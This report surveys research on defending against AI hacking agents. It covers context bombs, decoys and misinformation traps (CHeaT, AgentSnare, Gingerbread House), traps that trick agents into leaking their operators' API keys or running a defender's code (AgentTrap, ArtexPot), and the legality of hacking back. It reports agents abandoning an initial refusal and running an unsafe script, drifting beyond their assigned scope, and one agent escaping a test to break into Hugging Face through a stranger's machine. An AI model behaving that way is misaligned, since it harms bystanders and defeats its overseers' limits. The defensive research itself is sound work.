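The abliterated model was a much worse attacker than the original. Its configurations gained administrator access in 1 of 43 runs (2.3%), compared with 8 of 39 (20.5%) for the original, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. They also took more than twice as long to reach their first critical action, at 28.4 and 29.9 minutes compared with 13.5.

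This is the most direct evidence on how much removing safeguards degrades a model, but Tracebit says it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone because the set-ups differed. Blackfrost's release also includes a built-in prompt that tells the model never to refuse and to treat the operator as its only authority. A more careful edit of the same weights might degrade the model less.

Attackers who switch to a less guarded model can lose capability even if the model has not been abliterated. In July's runs without a context bomb, Opus gained administrator access 93% of the time and GLM 5.2 did so 64% of the time. The original Qwen managed 20.5% in September, although the two tests may not be strictly comparable. This disadvantage may not last. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, which draws on tests of 26 models, reports that early releases rarely gained higher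 privileges, but several newer ones did so routinely.

Tracebit did find a text that stopped both versions of Qwen in initial tests, but it was an ordinary prompt injection, a forged instruction telling the agent to halt. It worked by getting the model to obey rather than refuse, so removing refusals does not prevent it. It even worked on the version whose built-in prompt gave authority only to the operator. However, Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model, and larger ones may be harder to command.

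### The October 2026 follow-up

On 21 October, the trade news site SecurityWeek reported that context bombs had cut the success of AI attacks by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold (Townsend, 2026, *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*). The article almost certainly describes Tracebit's October study, *Making attacking agents pay*, which has the same subject and measures. Tracebit had widened the term "context bomb" to cover any trap that shapes an agent's decisions through what it finds, and the new traps relied mainly on false leads and wasted work. The 91% figure is therefore not mainly a result about refusals, though it is easy to mistake for one, partly because July's fall from 57% to 5% is also a cut of 91%.

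One of the nine traps was a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. Another drew the agent into real work cracking encrypted files, and a third offered to recover data through a slow service that needed repeated attempts. A trap called Grandstanding was meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

Tracebit tested the traps separately and all together on seven models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Claude Opus, GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. The agents started with limited permissions in a simulated AWS environment and had two hours. Unlike the July baseline, this one included ordinary canaries, so the comparison measured what the new traps added to them.

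With all nine traps in place, Astra's runs took nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. GLM identified one decoy service as effectively endless after the service had returned the same six fragments over 825 pages. GLM wrote "The treadmill MUST end somewhere" while caught in another trap.

Tracebit calculates the cost per objective by dividing all spending on the model, including on failed runs, by the number of objectives reached. If spending rises by a factor $k$ and the number of objectives falls to a fraction $f$ of its former level, the cost per objective rises by a factor of $k/f$. For example, if the number of objectives halves, an 11.5-fold rise in spending makes the cost per objective 23 times as high. An operator with a large budget might accept the higher cost, particularly if the first objective is the valuable one. The long running times include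 work agents did after reaching an objective, so they overstate how long the traps protected the target.

The average time to a first objective can mislead in the other direction, because it excludes runs that never reached one. With one trap, GPT-5.6 Cyber reached no objective in six of its ten runs, so the average covers only the other four.

The simulated account is another source of error. In a November article about its testing methods, Tracebit says agents had recognised its imitation of AWS, found footholds left by earlier agents, and completed attacks that its scoring program missed. Missed attacks would make a defence look better if they were more common when traps were present, and leftover footholds would make the agents look more capable. Tracebit now gives every run a fresh environment and runs each model ten times per technique, alongside a control.

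The fake security report had the most varied effects. On its own, it reduced the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached any objective. Some agents believed its warnings and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses unexploited. Astra, however, reached its objectives sooner with the report, perhaps because the supposed canaries it listed were real targets.

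## Can decoys and false data divert an agent without hidden instructions?

Decoys and false data can divert an attacking agent without giving it instructions, because the agent chooses each step based on what it believes about the target. A false version number doesn't rely on the agent obeying a command, as Mantis does, or on triggering a refusal, as a context bomb does. Simple lies like this stopped an agent running on a 2024 model but hardly slowed agents running on 2026 models. Two systems from 2026 did much better against recent models. One builds a fake computer around the agent as it explores, and the other moves the agent to a copy of the website.

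### The false clues in CHeaT

CHeaT is a free tool that plants deceptive text in a defender's files, web pages and service banners. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Its 15 techniques are grouped under six tactics. Eleven of the techniques depend on misinformation, and only one requires prompt injection.

| Tactic | Example | Weakness it exploits |
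|---|---|---|
| Mislead perception | A log entry claims that an update fixed every known flaw | Trust in unverified text |
| Divert attention | A false version number suggests a famous flaw | Bias towards flaws that are common in training text |
| Specialised lures | A message contains a private link that an experienced person would distrust | The same bias, and trust in unverified text |
| Model corruption | A file lists dozens of flaws that don't exist | Limited memory |
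| Role manipulation | A notice forbids security testing on the machine | Safety training |
| Forced code execution | A supposed security fix runs the defender's script | Trust in unverified text |

Role manipulation includes triggering refusals, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described about a year before Tracebit's context bombs.

CHeaT hides a version number from models by adding invisible control characters after it. A person using an ordinary editor still sees the number, but a model tends to read it as deleted. The trick exploits tokenisation, which splits text into the fragments a model processes. Control characters are rare in training text, so models interpret them unreliably. The same characters can show whether a person or a model stole a fake password, because the two will copy out different strings.

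The lures rely on training bias. Hacking tutorials are full of leaked passwords, "admin" accounts and a few famous flaws, and agents go after anything that resembles them. In one example, the agent followed a link even though its address labelled it a trap. In another test, PentestGPT explored a file server where one directory, with a name suggesting private documents, contained 250 nested folders. In 20 trials, it consistently reached the bottom without any hidden instruction to do so, so the directory names in Mantis's endless tree probably also helped draw agents in.

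Some of CHeaT's traps exploit an agent's limited memory by burying useful information under false leads. PentestGPT keeps a written list of possible tasks and picks the next one from it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues started with a list that included an obviously good task, logging in with verified credentials, and then added irrelevant ones. After they had added about 60 tasks, or 10,000 tokens, the agent's accuracy in choosing the right task fell from 100% to around 20%. The good task was still in the model's input, which was well under the model's length limit.

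### From single clues to whole attacks

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested the traps one at a time. They placed 249 payloads in 17 kinds of text, such as scan results and configuration files, and showed them to three agents (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal) running on four models. The average success rate ranged from 55% with GPT-4o to 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the researchers counted misinformation as successful once it entered the agent's notes, so these rates may overstate how often it would change the course of an attack.

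They also tried wrapping the same payloads in prompt injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. This helped a few techniques but generally lowered the success rate, often because the model or its provider detected the manipulation.

To test complete attacks, the researchers ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 capture-the-flag machines. The agent attacked each machine three times without CHeaT and three times with ten traps, which the researchers drew at random from the most effective combinations of technique and location. With the traps, the agent failed in all 33 runs and never identified a way in. The paper's claim of 100% protection refers to this result.

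The claim needs some qualification, because even without traps the agent never broke into four of the 11 machines. It made 14 initial break-ins on the other seven. The testers also seem to have sometimes helped the agent past a stage it had failed, since on one machine it found the way in only once but exploited it three times. A fall from 14 break-ins to none is far too large to be chance, but the evidence comes from one agent running on one model from 2024.

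### Why newer agents dropped the clues

*AgentSnare* compared 13 static traps, covering all six of CHeaT's tactics, and found that they made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and three other recent models. Wang and colleagues then examined the agents' logs to find out why the traps failed.

Six of the traps had nothing to do with the weakness the agent was investigating, so it ignored them. Five gave the agent something to check and then failed the check. For example, when a planted note mentioned a user account with a weak password, the agent looked at the list of users, found no such account and moved on. The remaining two used control characters to disguise text. The agent worked out the real text and continued with an exploit it had already verified.

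The test may have been harder on CHeaT than the original, because Wang and colleagues had to adapt traps designed for files and network services to web applications. Even so, the logs show that a false clue diverts an agent only if it fits the agent's current theory, survives a quick check and gives the agent something further to pursue, and a single planted sentence rarely does all three.

### What decides whether the agent takes the decoy?

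Suppose an agent attacks an online shop. The shop's download page has a real flaw that lets a request in a certain form retrieve any file on the server. The shop also has a decoy, and a comment in the home page's source code mentions it. The decoy is a maintenance login without a password. The agent reads the home page first and learns of both leads at about the same time.

We can roughly model the agent as comparing the leads by $p/c$, where $p$ is the chance of success it would assign to a lead and $c$ is the number of tool calls it expects to need. Agents don't normally calculate this explicitly, and the numbers below are invented.

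| Situation | Download page | Maintenance login | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has read the home page | 0.2/10 = 0.02 | 0.3/3 = 0.10 | Try the login |
| The login leads to an almost empty server | 0.2/10 = 0.02 | 0.02/4 = 0.005 | Return to the download page |
| The login leads to a database password that works | 0.2/10 = 0.02 | 0.5/5 = 0.10 | Stay in the decoy |

The agent tries the decoy first because doing so takes little effort, even though a login without a password ought to look suspicious. What happens next depends on what the agent finds there. If the server is almost empty, the shop's decoy has used up only three of the perhaps 200 tool calls that the operator allows.

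A decoy works best when an agent finds it before confirming a real weakness. If the agent in this example had tested the download page first and retrieved a harmless file, it might have given the real flaw a 90% chance of success within four more calls. The download page would then score 0.9/4, or about 0.23, and the agent would ignore the login.

*Optional Traps* (2026) studies the same choice in a laboratory, using decoys that agents can ignore because they can exploit a real weakness instead. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human red-teamers. It concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for entirely different reasons than on humans.

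### AgentSnare: a fake server that grows

AgentSnare is designed to keep the agent in the decoy by making each check lead to another promising discovery. A proxy in front of the web application adds breadcrumbs to its replies, including comments in the page source, extra response headers and entries in the file that lists pages search engines should skip. They all point to a maintenance login that needs no password. The application otherwise works as before, and its real flaw stays open.

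An agent that logs in reaches ShadowOS, an imitation of a server's operating system. Whenever the agent looks somewhere new, a small language model invents what it finds there. A conventional program, the virtual kernel, checks the invention, stores it and handles later commands that involve it. Wang and colleagues write the model's task in round $t$ as

$$(\tilde{o}_t,\ \Delta W_t) = M_\theta(h_t,\ a_t,\ W_t,\ \mathcal{F}_t,\ q)$$

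The model $M_\theta$ receives the history of the agent's actions inside the decoy ($h_t$), its current command ($a_t$), a ledger of every fact established so far ($W_t$), the discoveries that could plausibly come next ($\mathcal{F}_t$), and a description of the real server ($q$). It proposes a reply ($\tilde{o}_t$) and the new facts needed to support it ($\Delta W_t$).

If the agent tries to open a configuration file that doesn't exist yet, for instance, the model might propose one containing a database address and an account name. The kernel checks that the proposal fits the command, agrees with the ledger and reveals no real secrets. If the proposal passes, the kernel records the file, the database host and the account so the agent finds the same things when it returns. If it fails, the agent receives an ordinary error message.

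Because a large model would be slow and expensive to use for these replies, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on one graphics card, using simulated attacks. For each move by a simulated attacker, a larger model proposed three possible replies. The simulator then sampled four reactions to each, and the researchers kept the reply that most often led the attacker to continue exploring the decoy. None of the resulting 24,807 training examples came from the applications used in the test.

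They compared AgentSnare with two other fake servers, which the agents reached through the same breadcrumbs. Cowrie is a widely used honeypot with a fixed set of files and scripted responses, and HoneyLLMd uses GPT-5.4-mini to write its replies. The comparison used the same models, the same 15 applications from the CVE-Bench benchmark and the same three attempts per pairing as the test of the static traps.

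| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Claims of success based on decoy evidence | Pairings exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 static traps | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

The zero is surprising because the agents still made many of their tool calls against the real application. Claude Opus 4.6 spent only 47% of its calls on the decoy, and it had exploited 13 of the 15 applications when they were undefended.

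Wasted calls alone probably don't explain such a large fall. The third column suggests the agents also lost track of which discoveries were real. They claimed success 724 times in 180 runs, and 648 of those claims used evidence from the decoy. An agent that thinks it has the answer has less reason to keep looking for the real flaw. AgentSnare also remained effective against Rouxii, an agent that looks for signs of a honeypot, although Rouxii based fewer of its claims on the decoy.

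All these results come from AgentSnare's developers, and no other group has repeated them yet. The real flaw remains reachable, so the application is safe only while the agent pursues the decoy instead.

### The Gingerbread House: moving the attacker to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that uses decoys mainly to identify an attacker, so it doesn't have to hold the agent's interest for long. It then sends that attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, called the shadow.

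The planning takes place before any attack. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike, without knowing which flaw is present. A second agent uses the list to design canaries, decoy pages, fake endpoints (addresses that programs can send requests to) and hints that lead to these pages and endpoints. Automatic checks reject any decoy page whose address the real application already uses.

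During an attack, a router uses fixed rules to classify visitors. It marks a visitor as a suspect if they send text typical of an attack or request many missing pages in a short time. If a visitor uses a canary, opens a decoy or attacks one of the places on the list, the router marks them as a confirmed attacker and sends all their new requests to the shadow. In the online shop, the agent would lose access to the real download page as soon as it tried the maintenance login, even if it recognised the decoy a moment later.

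Roh and colleagues tested the defence on the 40 critical applications in CVE-Bench and on 20 new ones that they had not used in designing it. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each entry gives the number of valid runs in which the attacker compromised the real application:

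| Attacker and applications | No defence | Static plan | Static plan with adaptive additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 38 | 0 of 31 | 0 of 39 |
| ARTEX, new applications | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

ARTEX's exploits often still worked, but they hit the shadow. This happened in 26 of its 51 valid runs under the static plan. The router identified ARTEX after a median of six requests on CVE-Bench and five on the new applications.

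It is unclear how much the decoys contributed. In 28 of those 51 runs, the router confirmed the agent as an attacker because it attacked a place on the list. The agent revealed itself by touching a fake endpoint or a decoy page in only the other 23. Roh and colleagues did not test a router that simply blocked the same visitors, which might have protected the real applications equally well. Moving the attacker may still have an advantage over blocking it, since an error message would reveal that the defence had noticed something.

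The decoys do seem to have helped when the planners misjudged the application. The list included the flawed code in only 22 of 39 plans for CVE-Bench. It missed the flaw in six applications that had valid runs and that ARTEX had compromised without a defence. The router still caught ARTEX in those six, through a decoy or an attack on another listed place. In one case, it caught ARTEX only after more than 31,000 requests to a page that didn't exist. An attacker that went straight to an unlisted flaw could have compromised the real application before the router reacted.

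ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs across the static and adaptive versions, including 20 in which none of its exploits had worked. Opus never did this in 80 runs, yet the static plan still cut its successes from 26 to 5. The defence can therefore protect an application even from an agent that doesn't report the fake secrets.

The defence depends on recognising the same visitor from one request to the next. This was easy in the experiment because all of an attacker's traffic came through a single channel. On the public internet, an attacker could change its address and appear as a new visitor. The experiment also had only one run per application and condition. There were no compromises in the 30 static-plan runs on applications that ARTEX had beaten when they were undefended, but the 95% confidence interval for the true compromise rate extends to 11.6%.

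### When is an adaptive decoy better than a static one?

In the Gingerbread House experiment, adapting to the attacker added little because the static plan had already prevented nearly every compromise. The adaptive version used Claude Opus 4.8 to read the attacker's recent requests and place new decoys, but only on the shadow, after the attacker had lost access to the real application. It also had stricter rules for confirming an attacker. Those rules are a more likely reason than the new decoys for the drop from five compromises to one when Opus was the attacker, though Roh and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant.

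*AgentTrap*, by a different team of Wang and colleagues, compares static and adaptive decoys. The researchers built a web application with a decoy endpoint next to a real SQL injection flaw that stayed reachable. The static decoy always gave the same response. The adaptive one used a language model to fit each response to the agent's earlier actions, and looked more exploitable the longer the agent persisted. An intermediate version also varied its responses but moved to its final stage after three interactions, whatever the agent did.

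Eight agents, each run with two models, made three attempts per model under each condition. They retrieved the flag through the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs with no defence, 44 with the static decoy, 43 with the intermediate version and 38 with the adaptive one.

Adaptation helped somewhat, but unevenly. Compared with no defence, the adaptive decoy prevented eight successful attacks, six of them by two agents, CAI and PentestAgent. Claude Code, running on two Claude models, succeeded in every run under every condition. The static decoy worked better against PentestGPT, allowing two successes in six runs compared with four for the adaptive one. Even if all the runs were independent, a gap as large as that between 44 and 38 would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

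AgentSnare showed a much larger benefit in a similar situation, where the real flaws also stayed reachable. Its adaptive server allowed no successful attacks, while Cowrie's fixed one allowed 19. One difference is that AgentTrap's decoy was a single endpoint, whereas AgentSnare gave the agent a whole server to explore, in which one discovery led to another.

Another experiment with AgentSnare suggests that adaptive replies work best when they stay consistent. The attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, exploited six of the 15 applications when they were undefended. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the replies, the attacker exploited four applications without the ledger and the virtual kernel, and one with them. It exploited none against the small trained model with the same support, compared with three against the untrained version. These numbers are small, but they fit the logs from the static traps, in which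 agents dropped clues that failed a simple check.

An adaptive decoy is therefore most useful when the real flaw stays reachable and the agent keeps checking what it finds. A defender who can reliably move an attacker to a copy has less need for an adaptive decoy. The static Gingerbread House plan cost about $2 per application to prepare and needed no language model during an attack. The adaptive version added nearly $2 per attack.

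## Can a trap turn the agent against its operator's own machine, and is that lawful?

In laboratory tests, researchers have used traps to make attacking agents send their operators' secret keys to the defender and run the defender's code on the machines the agents work from. The most successful traps, from late 2026, contain no planted instruction. A private defender who ran code on a machine that a real intruder was using would probably commit a crime in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The machine might also belong to one of the attacker's earlier victims.

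### Asking the agent for its operator's key

A harness normally needs an API key to use a commercial model. The key is a secret string that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. *AgentTrap*, the October 2026 system in which Wang and colleagues placed a decoy beside a real SQL injection flaw, is designed to make the agent reveal this key.

The decoy is a sentinel endpoint, an address that the application's normal pages never use but that an automated search will find. Its adaptive replies draw on the application's actual state, which helps keep them consistent with the real site. They reveal little at first, because a single visit may only be exploration. After more targeted attacks show that the agent is committed, the endpoint responds that privileged access requires an API key. An agent that believes this searches its own machine, finds the operator's key and submits it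 as another value to try.

The adaptive trap captured a key in 9 of 48 runs, all with two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent. The table compares the adaptive trap with a version that asked for the key after three interactions, whatever the agent had done.

| Agent and model | Keys captured, fixed timing | Keys captured, adaptive | Flags taken, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
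| CAI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| PentestAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| PentestAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The evidence for waiting until the agent commits is still weak. Fixed timing captured five keys and adaptive timing captured nine. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly 40% of the time, even if all the runs were independent.

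A trap can also capture the agent's key without protecting the application. The last two columns imply that in at least two of the nine runs, the agent gave up its key and still took the flag.

CAI's failure is more surprising because its prompt includes an explicit instruction to inspect the target's responses for malicious content. Its developers also knew the danger. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops CAI, and Rynning used it as the victim in *Cybersecurity AI*, their 2025 study of hijacked security tools. The study compared prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an old flaw in which a web page runs code hidden in text that it should only display, and described several layers of protection for the tool. But AgentTrap's request looked like a missing parameter in an exploit that was nearly working, rather than an injected command.

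### Why the other six agents kept their keys

Three of the agents (AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT) ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Wang and colleagues report that these models identified the endpoint as an attempt to steal credentials and refused to disclose the key.

Strix's key stayed secret for a different reason. Its attack tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the process that stores the key, so even a completely deceived model could not have sent the key. The remaining two agents, pentest-ai and PentAGI, never disclosed a key either, but Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

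The trap captured no keys in 18 runs with Claude and nine in 30 runs with DeepSeek. No agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek models, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the model's effect from the harness's. The refusals in the logs suggest that the model made much of the difference, as does the gap between the two DeepSeek models. On CAI and PentestAgent, the adaptive trap captured a key in all six runs with the smaller Flash model and in three of six with Pro.

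Strix's protection is more dependable for an operator than a model's refusal. A refusal is a learned tendency that a more plausible request might overcome. To get the key out of Strix, a defender would first have to break through the sandbox.

### Running the defender's code without giving an order

Mantis counterattacked by planting an instruction to download and run a file, and CHeaT offered the agent a fake security fix. *ArtexPot* instead puts the danger in material that an intruder would want anyway. It is a set of seven fake web services that NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, built to attack ARTEX and published on 28 November 2026. The company calls them "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back".

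David (2026), in *ARTEX Honeypots*, describes three classes of flaw that they exploit:

- **Flaws in the agent's own tools.** One honeypot exposes what seems to be a site's source code. The agent downloads it with a standard tool, and a bug in that tool runs the defender's code.
- **File formats that can contain code.** Three honeypots offer backups and other files that run code when the agent opens them in the usual way.
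- **Risks that the agent knowingly accepts.** The other three put working credentials behind a helper program that the agent has to run. NebuSec reports that the agent saw the danger and ran the program anyway, because the credentials were real.

NebuSec tested an unmodified copy of ARTEX, starting each run in a fresh container, which separates a program and its files from the rest of the computer. It ran ARTEX three times with each of two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, on each of the first six honeypots. NebuSec's code ran inside the container in 33 of these 36 runs. The fastest success took 27 seconds, and most took under three minutes. NebuSec then used what it had learned to build the seventh honeypot, which worked in all eight of its runs.

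The trap counted as a success only if it connected back to NebuSec's server and then completed four tasks using code that NebuSec wrote after the connection opened. This showed that NebuSec could run more or less any code it chose.

Such access would have exposed the operator's model key, the database password and the key that secures logins to the control console. In the version NebuSec tested, these were all in one container, where ARTEX also ran its control program, all its agents and every command they issued, with full administrator rights. However, NebuSec did not break out of the container onto the computer underneath.

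Direct prompt injection failed in the same study. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that NebuSec planted eight such prompts, and that the agent downloaded seven and obeyed none. Seventeen attempts to insert commands into the agent's tools also failed. ArtexPot's successful traps contained no instructions, so training a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources would not have fixed the vulnerabilities they used.

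The 33 of 36 result comes from six scenarios that NebuSec chose after studying one version of one tool, and the two models received different tasks. The result does not establish a 92% chance of catching the next ARTEX agent, particularly as modified copies of the software are in circulation.

### Refusal, disguise and persistence

Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, independently took over ARTEX and published its result on the same day. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) first exploited what he calls scope drift, the agent's tendency to move on to systems outside its assignment. He set ARTEX to attack his own company's domain and gave one subdomain an address that referred to whichever machine looked it up. ARTEX found the subdomain and began preparing to attack itself.

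The consultancy next tried to get the agent to run code. According to The Hacker News, a fake leaked key led the agent to a script, which it at first refused to run because it correctly judged this to be unsafe. The consultancy's server then returned misleading errors that made running the script look like ordinary troubleshooting. The agent ran it, giving the consultancy a command line inside the ARTEX container. This was a single documented run with one model, GLM-5.3, but it shows that an agent can be misled into running a script it initially refused to run.

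a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported a related result on 20 November in *How I tricked a hacking agent into running my code*. Its researcher put a series of verification challenges in front of a target in an offline laboratory. One of the challenges involved a program that the agent had to deal with to get any further. According to Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the post, agents ran the program in under 10% of trials at first. Once the researcher had scrambled the program's code to make it hard to read, they ran it in nearly 100%. There were about 100 trials, using models that included DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

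The post attributes this to reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks and so encourages shortcuts. The models might also have been following a sensible rule, to read a program before running it, and had no good alternative once the program became too hard to read. Either explanation fits what ARTEX did in NebuSec's third class of trap, where it weighed a risk against a reward and took the risk. An operator who wants an agent to persist through obstacles will probably get some of this behaviour too.

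### What a sandbox would protect

An operator can prevent much of this with ordinary engineering. David recommends giving each task a disposable sandbox, keeping secrets out of it and restricting its network access.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox probably matters most. The harness can hold the model key in a separate process, call the model from there and send only the resulting commands into the sandbox, much as Strix does. If a trap takes over the sandbox, the key isn't there to steal. Deleting the sandbox after each task also prevents the defender from staying in it while the agent moves on to other targets.

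Restricting network access is less effective here than in most software, because the agent must be able to reach its target, and the defender controls that target. Even if the sandbox could contact no other address, the defender's code could send whatever it found back to the target server.

Even with isolation, whatever the agent needs for its work stays exposed. Depending on the harness, this could include its notes, its tools and data stolen from the target. A decoy can still waste the agent's time or feed it false results.

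ARTEX had few of these protections. "ARTEX offers no sandboxing and everything is mashed together," Joensen wrote. According to The Hacker News, Café Security Research reviewed the source code without running it and found that ARTEX skips its engine's built-in approval step for every agent. It also applies limits on permitted targets only to its own records, not to the commands the agents run.

A competent developer could fix these faults, so the high success rates may not last. But fixes won't reach every copy. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that other users had made more than 12,000 copies of the project by the time ARTEX's author withdrew the code in October. Careless operators may keep using vulnerable versions for years, while the most capable ones will probably be the first to isolate their agents.

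### What US law says about hacking back

The researchers controlled both sides of these experiments, so they did not need anyone else's permission. The main US statute governing the use of such a trap against a real intruder is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A separate provision covers knowingly transmitting a program or command to intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The act applies to practically any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad.

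The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts the authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not a private victim acting in self-defence. The Justice Department has long advised victims not to hack back.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but it excludes measures that give unauthorised access to someone else's system or substantially harm it. The act could therefore cover a decoy, but not a remote command line on the attacker's machine. It expired in September 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily that November, so a defender would also need to check that it is still in force.

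Members of Congress have tried to loosen the rules. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or to disrupt or monitor the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first. The bill would not have protected them from civil lawsuits, and the defence would not have covered deliberate remote access to an intermediary's computer, such as a hijacked server the attacker was working through. Senators Steve Daines and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced a bill in 2021 that would only have required the government to study the idea. Neither bill passed.

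### UK and EU rules

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be even less favourable to such traps. Its basic offence is causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A defender whose trap makes the agent's machine run a program seems to fit this description. The act counts copying data as access, so a trap that only makes the agent copy out its key might also fit. A further offence covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so.

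In December 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Looking for flaws in good faith is a different activity from taking over an intruder's machine.

In the EU, Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right", at least when the offender gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. A defender could argue that an agent that runs every file it finds has no security measure to get past. This argument is somewhat plausible for an unsandboxed ARTEX, but the directive only sets a minimum, so member states may have stricter laws. The directive also separately covers interference with systems and data.

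The advice that accompanied the ARTEX attacks of 2026 is consistent with the statutes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an eight-point plan on 24 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the plan recommends honeytokens and tripwires to give early warning, use up the agent's time and keep it away from real assets. The plan does not include counterattacks. David reports that NebuSec itself warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions.

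### Does it count as access if the trap only answers?

A defender might reply that a honeypot never enters anyone's computer. It stays on the defender's own server and sends a file only when an intruder requests it. The agent itself downloads the file and runs it, using permissions its operator gave it. On this view, the trap resembles the dye pack a bank hides among its banknotes, which stains a robber's money and clothes after the robber takes it away.

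The comparison to a bank's dye pack works for a file that only spoils the stolen goods. It fits less well once the file lets the defender look around the operator's machine, because a dye pack doesn't let the bank into the robber's house. People who write Trojan horses, harmful programs disguised as useful ones, also wait for their victims to download them, and that doesn't excuse them. An operator who lets an agent run programs has not obviously agreed to let the target control the machine, especially when the target obtained the supposed agreement by a trick.

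The lawyer Stewart Baker and the law professor Orin Kerr argued over a similar point in 2012. Baker suggested that victims might have authority to follow their stolen data onto the thief's machine, because the data was still theirs. Kerr replied that authority comes from the owner of the computer, regardless of who owns the data on it. Kerr's reading seems closer to the wording of the statute, and it would count against ArtexPot even though the agent fetches the code itself.

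Under the US act, the likely position therefore depends on what the trap causes to happen on the agent's machine. These are readings of the statute, and courts may see some cases differently:

| Trap | Effect on the agent's machine | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy, canary or tarpit | The agent reads false data | Generally lawful |
| Request for a key | The agent sends a secret to the defender | Disputed, but using the key would probably be unauthorised access |
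| Code that reports the machine's details and stops | The defender's program runs and returns information | Probably unauthorised access |
| Remote command line | The defender can run any command | Almost certainly unauthorised access |

The third row covers the most restrained kind of counterattack. NebuSec designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and then disconnect. That greatly reduces the possible harm, but the basic US offence covers obtaining information.

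Some agents disclose a lot without any counterattack. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes how ARTEX agents sent their operating memory, including records of their campaigns, in requests to Amazon decoys that imitated services for accessing language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec captured another agent's full instructions with a fake AI service that never ran the attacker's tools. In both cases the defender read what arrived at its own server, which is much safer legally than sending code back.

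### When the machine belongs to someone else

A trap acts on whatever machine runs the agent's commands, which may not belong to the operator. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the agent first took over a third party's unsecured sandbox and used it as a base. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* calls the sandbox "a stranger's machine". If Hugging Face's servers had carried a trap like ArtexPot, the defender's code could well have run on the third party's computer.

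The third party would then have suffered two intrusions, the second by an identifiable company that could pay damages. The US act allows people who suffer enough loss to sue, and the innocent owner of a hijacked server might do so even though a criminal operator probably wouldn't.

Stolen keys create a similar problem. Cybernews reports that the agents in Amazon's investigation searched for exposed API keys, checked that they worked and pooled them to pay for more searches. A defender who used AgentTrap on such an agent could capture a key belonging to an earlier victim. Reporting the key to the provider would help that victim, but running up charges on it to punish the attacker would bill the victim instead.

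Scope drift can hurt bystanders too. Joensen pointed ARTEX at itself, but a defender who pointed a decoy name at another company's server would direct an attack at that company. A mistake in the address could have the same effect.

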